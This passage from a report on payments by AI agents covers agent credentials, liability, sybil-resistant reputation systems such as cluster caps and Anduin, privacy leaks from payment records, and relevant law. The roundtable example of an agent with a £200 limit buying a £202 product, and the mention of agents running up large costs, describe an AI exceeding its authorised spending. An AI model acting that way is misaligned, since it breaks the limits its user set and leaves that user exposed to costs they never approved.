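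How much this helps with accountability depends on how the credential identifies the user. South and colleagues would allow it to link to an email account, an employer's user account or a stronger form of digital identity. An email account that anyone can open in a minute is only another pseudonym, so a credential tied to one would prove that somebody had authorised the agent without identifying that person.

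According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, an ordinary OAuth token also can't link an agent's activity with different counterparties, or connect an agent to other agents it created. A lasting ID could do both, but attackers could steal it or use it to single out particular agents and their users.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol comes closest to preserving evidence of a buyer's instructions. Shen and colleagues describe its signed mandates, which limit what an agent may spend on a user's behalf. A demonstration described at the June roundtable combined the protocol with x402. Gong wants firms to keep a fuller record that links the instructions, budget, price quote, payment and delivery receipt, so that an auditor could reconstruct the transaction. No common standard for such a record exists yet.

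### Agent credentials in late 2026

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to judge whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. Participants in the June 2026 roundtable thought that the technology for signed credentials existed but that few people used it.

Payment companies have since been the most active. Mastercard and Visa, which already had their own systems for verifying agents, began a joint "Know-Your-Agent" project with the payments company Ant International in September 2026. The name echoes the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check identities. According to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent* (2026), the project aims to help card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted agents while each keeps its own risk controls. McConvey (2026),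 in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, lists marketplaces among the businesses the project should help.

A second project overlaps with this one. *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reported in August that the stablecoin company Rain and about two dozen firms had formed a group to standardise how users authorise agents' payments and how firms manage the risks. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reported that Visa released a new version of its own agent wallet, Visa CLI, in November. Roundtable participants had warned that competing Know Your Agent schemes could leave the market as fragmented as today's payment systems.

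Gong divides Know Your Agent into five checks: who operates the agent and is responsible for it, what it can do, what it is allowed to do, how a particular action came about, and who can stop or remedy that action. A public registration provides very little of this information. The schemes also differ in who issues the credential and what it connects.

| Scheme | Who issues it | What it connects | State in late 2026 |
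|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 registration | Anyone, through the registry | An agent number, an owner's address and a declared wallet | More than 530,000 registrations |
| Instance ID (Chan and colleagues) | Usually the deployer | One session and facts about it | Research proposal |
| Delegation credential (South and colleagues) | The user | The agent, the user and the agent's permissions | Research proposal built on existing login standards |
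| Card-network verification | The card network | A verified agent and, through the card's issuer, a cardholder | In use, with shared standards in development |

Of the four, card-network verification leads most directly to a name, but it covers only agents that pay through the card networks. Most x402 wallets do not belong to such a scheme.

Dishonest operators can avoid any marketplace that asks for a credential, so verification protects buyers only where the marketplace refuses or restricts agents without one. Roundtable participants expected that merchants would eventually decide which agents could buy from them. The main advantage of graph inference over credentials is that it doesn't need the operator's cooperation, but it produces only a cluster of wallets, while a credential could supply a name.

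### Who answers for the harm

An agent's user, operator and developer, and the platform that holds its wallet or hosts the marketplace, may be one party or several. Identifying one of them doesn't show which is responsible.

Under existing law, as Clifford Chance's notes describe it, an AI agent can't be the responsible party because it can't own assets, make contracts or bear liability. Gong places responsibility with the person or firm that delegated the task. But that party may depend on a model, a wallet and data that others supply, and Gong warns that compensation may be slow if responsibility is split among them.

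The roundtable notes record opinions, not settled law, and the participants disagreed. Some thought existing payment rules could cover a consumer purchase made under clear instructions if the agent's operator was a regulated firm or worked through one. They thought a large shop that provides an agent to help customers on its own site should be responsible for what the agent does. Businesses could divide responsibility among themselves by contract. Others saw a basic gap, because the law has no recognised way to delegate payment authority to an AI agent. Shen and colleagues also regard liability for agents' actions as an open problem.

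In one example from the roundtable, an agent may spend at most £200 and finds the product for £202. If the agent buys it, the user may blame the operator, the operator may blame the developer, and the seller may never have known about the limit. A payment graph would show only the £202 payment. Participants expected agents' spending to lead to lawsuits soon, including in cases where an agent ran up large costs while honestly pursuing its user's goal.

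Participants also worried about whom regulators can reach. Banks and other regulated payment firms would bear most of the compliance burden, while the rules might not cover the companies that supply the technology and the payment protocols. A victim may therefore find it easiest to pursue a party that had little to do with the harm.

Linking pseudonyms can help distinguish fraud from a software fault. One failed delivery by a seller's agent might be a fault, but that is much less likely if the same party kept the money and started again under a new pseudonym. This conclusion depends on the cluster being correct, and it applies to whoever controls the money. A developer whose software many sellers use, or a platform that only holds their wallets, may have had no part in the fraud.

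## Accountability, surveillance and ways to limit linking

A marketplace can discourage fraud without identifying the fraudsters. It can limit what anyone gains by opening extra wallets and steer buyers towards sellers whose reputations would be expensive to fake. Two proposals from 2026 would do this using the public payment graph, but the same graph lets competitors and other outsiders watch what agents buy.

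### Capping a cluster's influence

Agent owners can cheaply get around the ERC-8004 registry's ban on self-review by posting from a new address. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of a review on Base at $0.0027, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in x402 payments, 259 times as much.

One recommendation is for the registry to limit influence per cluster instead of per address. The registry would cluster reviewers who share a first funder or a verified identity, and cap how much each cluster can contribute to an agent's score.

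Suppose ten customers have each given an agent a score of 80. The agent's owner then opens ten wallets and posts a score of 100 from each. This raises the average to 90 and costs less than three cents in total review fees. If the registry recognised the ten wallets as one cluster and counted them as a single reviewer, the average would rise only to 81.8.

The cap alone wouldn't be enough, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Xiong and colleagues also recommend a fixed range for scores and a median or trimmed average instead of a plain average. They would extend the ban on self-review to every wallet in the owner's funding cluster.

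Nobody appears to have built or tested this combination. It would work only as well as the grouping does. For example, the 80 coordinated wallets on Base that the first-funder rule missed would each have kept a separate vote.

### Rating sellers by the flow of payments

Anduin, a rating system from Ramji and colleagues at Circle, the company that issues USDC, rates sellers separately for each buyer without grouping wallets by owner. It uses payments already on the blockchain, so nobody has to write a review or give a name. The researchers collected 66.1 million x402 payments and based their ratings on the 24.4 million, worth $3.83 million, made in the 90 days to 21 June.

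Suppose Ana's agent has paid a weather service $4 and now needs a mapping service. Ben and Carla, two other customers of the weather service, have already used a mapping service. Ben paid each service $8, and Carla paid each $1. Anduin treats each payment as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid, and calculates how much could flow from Ana to the mapping service through the weather service and its other customers.

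In the simplest version the rating is 4, because everything has to pass through Ana's own $4 pipe. Many sellers tie because of this limit. The second version gives Ben and Carla each a separate copy of Ana's pipe, so 4 can flow through Ben and 1 through Carla, for a rating of 5. The third version pools the two copies into one pipe of width 8. Ben can then use the capacity that Carla doesn't need, and the rating is 8.

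A dishonest owner of a mapping service can open any number of wallets and have them pay the service. This costs only network fees, because the money stays with the owner. But to affect Ana's ratings, the wallets must also have paid the weather service, and the owner doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that fake customers can't raise a seller's rating above the amount they have spent with outside sellers. A rating of 8 would therefore cost the owner at least $8, no matter how many wallets the owner used.

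The usual alternative, collaborative filtering, counts how many customers two sellers share, so a fake customer who has paid the weather service a fraction of a cent has as much influence as Ben.

The researchers tested the ratings on the 813 buyers who later paid a new seller. They checked how often each method had ranked that seller first, then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to put a fake seller at or near the top of all 813 lists.

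| Method | Ranked the buyer's next seller first | Cost of first place on every list | Cost of a top-25 place on every list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, one shared pipe | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, separate copies | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, pooled copies | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

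The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total. First place therefore costs an attacker 20 percent of their spending under the best version of Anduin and 0.9 percent under collaborative filtering, which predicts purchases about equally well. (Anduin's best prediction rate, 25.5 percent, comes from counting the days on which a buyer paid a seller instead of the amounts. The researchers give no attack cost for that version, because an attacker would have to spend time as well as money.)

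An attacker with a narrower goal would pay much less. Taking first place on the largest buyer's list would cost $291, or 2.3 percent of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. An attacker who could divert more than $291 would make a profit.

The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing suppliers and that no honest customer has ever paid the fake seller. It therefore doesn't cover a seller who serves real customers for a while and then stops delivering. Anduin also can't distinguish satisfied customers from cheated ones, since both have paid. If an agent took money for forecasts and never sent them, each victim's payment could raise the agent's rating for other buyers. Repeat purchases would be a better sign of satisfaction, but about half of the buyer–seller pairs had only one payment.

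Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer with no history. It also gives worse results when several agents share a wallet, because it treats their purchases as one customer's. Ramji and colleagues suggest giving each agent its own key or marking its payments. Either would improve the ratings but also make each agent easier to track.

### Who bears a wrong link

A cap based on shared funding can harm honest customers who use the same custodial platform. Suppose a seller does poor work, and 20 customers of one platform each give it a score of 20, while five unrelated reviewers each give it 95. The plain average is 35. If the registry mistakes the 20 customers for one person and counts them once, the average becomes 82.5. The customers lose most of their influence, and anyone who relies on the score is misled.

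The wider ban on self-review could make this worse. If the platform had also funded the seller's own wallet, the registry would treat all 20 customers as the seller's accomplices and reject their reviews, leaving a score of 95.

Bans and frozen funds would do more damage. A marketplace that bars a whole cluster because of one fraudulent wallet punishes every customer of the platform for a stranger's conduct. Those customers didn't choose how the platform funds its wallets. The platform could confirm that its customers are separate, but it might have to hand over their records.

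Shared funding alone therefore seems a reasonable basis for a small, reversible measure such as a cap, but a poor one for a ban. Anduin largely avoids the problem because it never holds one wallet responsible for another's behaviour, although a shared wallet can still distort its ratings.

### What an agent's payments reveal

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues warn in their survey of agent payments that transaction histories expose counterparties and timing, from which others may infer workflows and strategies. Suppose a company's agent pays a business registry, a patent database and a seller of satellite images within an hour, and pays all three again every Monday. Anyone who connects the wallet to the company learns who its suppliers are. The order of the payments suggests a workflow, and the payments together might suggest that the company is planning to buy a competitor.

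Individuals could be exposed in similar ways. In *Privacy for Agentic AI* (2025), Schneier expects useful assistants to combine personal information with records of their users' transactions, and argues that people will need to trust them as much as they now trust an email provider or smartphone. Schneier works for Inrupt, which is building a wallet for such data, so his warning also supports his employer's product. Even so, hiding payments from the public would not hide them from the company that runs the assistant.

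Some of this exposure is easy to demonstrate because individually settled x402 payments are public. In the test of Anduin, past payments helped predict a buyer's next new supplier, and a competitor could make the same prediction from the same data.

Requests can reveal information even without a payment record. One example, from a reply to Crapis and Buterin in *ZK API Usage Credits*, is a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models. Differences in response time revealed whether two requests began with the same text, with near-perfect accuracy (an AUC of 0.99). The developers have fixed the flaw, but according to the reply, other servers that reuse earlier computation may leak information in the same way.

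The more serious harms remain unproven. Nobody appears to have measured how well an outsider can reconstruct a company's workflow or strategy from its agents' payments, or documented a person or firm harmed by such tracing. The concern is still reasonable, because the record is permanent and an observer needs only one outside fact to connect a wallet to its user.

### Records that serve auditors and observers

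A record that proves what a payment was for can also help strangers trace the payment. *Agent-OSI* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent pays another to generate an image. The seller signs a quote containing a fingerprint of the buyer's request and a single-use number, and accepts a payment only if it matches the quote. After finishing the work, the seller signs a record that refers to the request, the payment and the image.

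References in the records let an auditor confirm which payment bought which image and prevent a buyer from using one receipt twice. But an observer who obtains the records can use the same references to connect the payer, the service and the time. Removing the references would protect the buyer but allow receipts to be reused. Xu and colleagues consider this conflict unsolved.

In the prototype, the seller's record also contains the address of the finished image. Anyone with that address can download the image, because the prototype doesn't yet restrict access. An auditor who only needed to confirm delivery could therefore see the work itself.

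Zhang, Xiang and colleagues describe the same trade-off from the auditor's side. The blockchain proves that a transfer happened, but not why it happened or which part of the chain from user to agent to service was responsible. They propose a single permanent record of the buyer's intention, the decision to allow the payment, the payment itself and the result. This record could settle many disputes that a payment graph can't, but it would also reveal far more to anyone who could read it.

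Privacy therefore depends heavily on who can read a record. *Privacy on x402*, a talk by Kothari, product lead of the privacy company Aztec, presents privacy as a series of choices about what to hide and from whom. More privacy can make payments slower or less convenient.

### One-time addresses

Using a new address for every payment removes the most obvious public sign that several payments went to, or came from, the same party, though the payments themselves remain visible.

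*HFIPay* (2026) proposes a system for paying people through easily remembered identifiers, with a one-time address for each deposit. According to the paper, the currency, amount, time and behaviour of the funding source may still act as fingerprints. An unusually specific amount could be enough to identify one payment. Recipients also weaken the protection if they always collect their money at the same address, because this links their earlier payments.

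*AESP* (Wang, 2026) applies one-time addresses to AI agents. The owner's software derives each address from a master key, and nobody without that key can tell from the addresses alone that they belong together. For each payment, the software also records in encrypted form which agent paid and under which spending policy, so the owner can reconstruct the full history for an audit.

Wang acknowledges that a transfer in either direction between a one-time address and the owner's main wallet links the two on the blockchain. This is a serious limitation for an agent that buys things, because its address needs money before it can pay. If that money comes from the main wallet, the link exists before the first purchase. Ling and colleagues used this kind of link to group x402 payers.

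AESP moves leftover money back to the main wallet in batches at irregular times, which is meant to make the addresses harder to match by timing. Wang plans to test this by applying co-spending and timing heuristics to 1,000 simulated transactions, with and without the precautions. The paper reports no results yet. Wang states that every address whose money has returned to the main wallet will remain linked to it, so the test will mainly show how well the other addresses are protected.

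### Paying for requests without linking them

Companies that sell access to language models usually identify each customer by an email address or credit card, so they can build a profile from the customer's questions. Paying on the blockchain for every question would be slow and leave a public trail. Davide Crapis, a co-author of ERC-8004, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, propose a system in which a user deposits money once, say 100 USDC, and then makes hundreds of requests. The provider knows that each request is paid for, but not who sent it or which requests came from the same user.

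The user first chooses a secret key and registers a fingerprint of it with the deposit. Each request then uses a numbered ticket, starting from 0. With it the user sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user's fingerprint is on the list of depositors and that the deposit can cover the request, but does not reveal which deposit it is. The condition for ticket *i* is:

(*i* + 1) × maximum price of a request ≤ deposit + refunds received so far

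With a deposit of $10 and a maximum price of $1, the user can make ten requests. If each actually costs 10 cents, the provider refunds $9 in total, and the user can make nine more.

The system also has to stop people from using one ticket for two requests. Each request reveals one point on a line, which the secret key and the ticket number determine:

*y* = key + slope × *x*

Here *x* comes from the content of the request. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line passes through it for every possible key. Two points determine the line, so (2, 13) and (5, 22) give a slope of 3 and a key of 7. Anyone who works out a cheat's key can take the deposit. The provider could also use the key to recognise the cheat's earlier requests, because the key determines the code attached to every ticket.

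Users therefore stay anonymous unless they break this one rule, which reveals their identity. Investigators don't have to infer anything from the payment graph, and an honest user can't be punished for somebody else's ticket.

Other kinds of misconduct, such as asking for instructions to build a weapon, require judgement. Crapis and Buterin propose a second deposit for these cases, which the provider can destroy but not keep, so that it has no financial reward for making false accusations. The provider must also record each penalty publicly, so outsiders can see how often it imposes them. A wrongly accused user still loses the money and may find it hard to appeal without giving up anonymity.

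Commenters who replied to the proposal identified several weaknesses. One simulated a later version of the design and recovered every user's full chain of requests from the provider's records. The provider could link each request to the previous one because the user sent back an encrypted balance that the provider had signed after that previous request. The design was then changed so that the user disguises the balance each time.

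Other weaknesses are harder to fix. A commenter on *ZK API Usage Credits* points out that the deposit is an ordinary public transaction, which an exchange may be able to connect to a name. If a new user appears minutes after a deposit, the timing suggests who it is. The wording and length of requests can also link them to each other. Another commenter replies that partial protection still has value, because even if a provider linked 80 percent of a user's requests, the remaining 20 percent might concern a completely different subject.

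The system also may not reliably pay the provider. Two commenters worry that users could spend most of a deposit on requests and then expose their own keys to reclaim the deposit before the provider collects payment. One group has built a demonstration, but it lacks the penalties that the design relies on to deter cheating.

### What each protection leaves visible

Some protections cover information outside the payment. Stantchev proposes a filter that removes personal details from an x402 request before the seller and facilitator receive it. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8126, a proposed standard that uses zero-knowledge proofs to protect the information used to verify an agent and gives the agent a risk score from 0 to 100. Xia, Li and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had reached final status.

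An auditor could also receive limited access. Xu and colleagues suggest receipts with selective disclosure, which would prove that a payment matches a task without showing everything about the task.

| Protection | What it hides | From whom | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time addresses (*HFIPay*, Wang) | That several payments involve the same party | The public | Amounts, times and transfers to or from a main wallet |
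| Encrypted notes (Wang) | Which agent and spending policy lay behind a payment | Anyone without the owner's key | The payment |
| Request filter (Stantchev) | Personal details in the request | The seller and facilitator | The payment and the rest of the request |
| Private credits (Crapis and Buterin) | Who sent a request, and which requests share a sender | The provider | The deposit, and each request's content and timing |
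| Private verification (ERC-8126) | Information used to check an agent | Those who rely on the check | The risk score |
| Selective receipts (Xu and colleagues) | Unneeded details of the task | Observers and, in part, auditors | That the payment matches the task |

These protections would also weaken the tools for accountability. A buyer who used a new address for every payment would leave no history for Anduin to use. Private credits would keep a provider from noticing that a series of suspicious requests came from one customer, unless the customer reused a ticket. Selective receipts look the most promising for accountability because they keep the evidence and restrict who sees it, but they are only a suggestion.

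### Legal duties

Rules against financial crime put pressure on payment companies to identify people. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets international standards against money laundering. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues conclude from these standards that crypto businesses need to identify and screen the parties to a payment. An agent choosing a seller usually doesn't do this, so it could make a technically valid payment to someone under sanctions.

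In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1113 has required crypto companies since 30 December 2024 to send the payer's and recipient's names with a transfer, even a small one. It doesn't apply to transfers between individuals without such a company. How it applies to x402 is less clear, because a facilitator submits payments without holding the money. Wang also leaves open how the EU's crypto rules and the American rules for money transmitters would apply to AESP.

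The US GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025 and due to take effect by January 2027, brings stablecoin issuers under the country's main anti-money-laundering law and requires them to be able to block and freeze payments. Circle can already freeze USDC, so an honest user could lose access to their money if a false link reached the issuer.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies can do with information about identifiable people. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is personal data for a holder who has realistic means of identifying the person, but not necessarily for other holders. An exchange that knows who owns a wallet is therefore clearly covered, while someone who has only the public ledger may not be. The law is more likely to apply to a tracer who gets better at attribution.

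A tracer covered by the GDPR needs a lawful reason to use the data and must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate. People can ask the tracer to correct errors. They have some protection against fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, which might include an automatic ban based on a funding cluster.

The GDPR also requires a contract when one company handles personal data on another's behalf. According to Stantchev, sellers and facilitators in x402 typically have no such contract with the agent's operator. That may be a breach if they are acting for the operator, but they might instead count as making their own decisions about the data, which would give them fuller duties. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a firm whose agents reveal its suppliers would have to seek a remedy elsewhere, for example in trade-secret law or its contracts.
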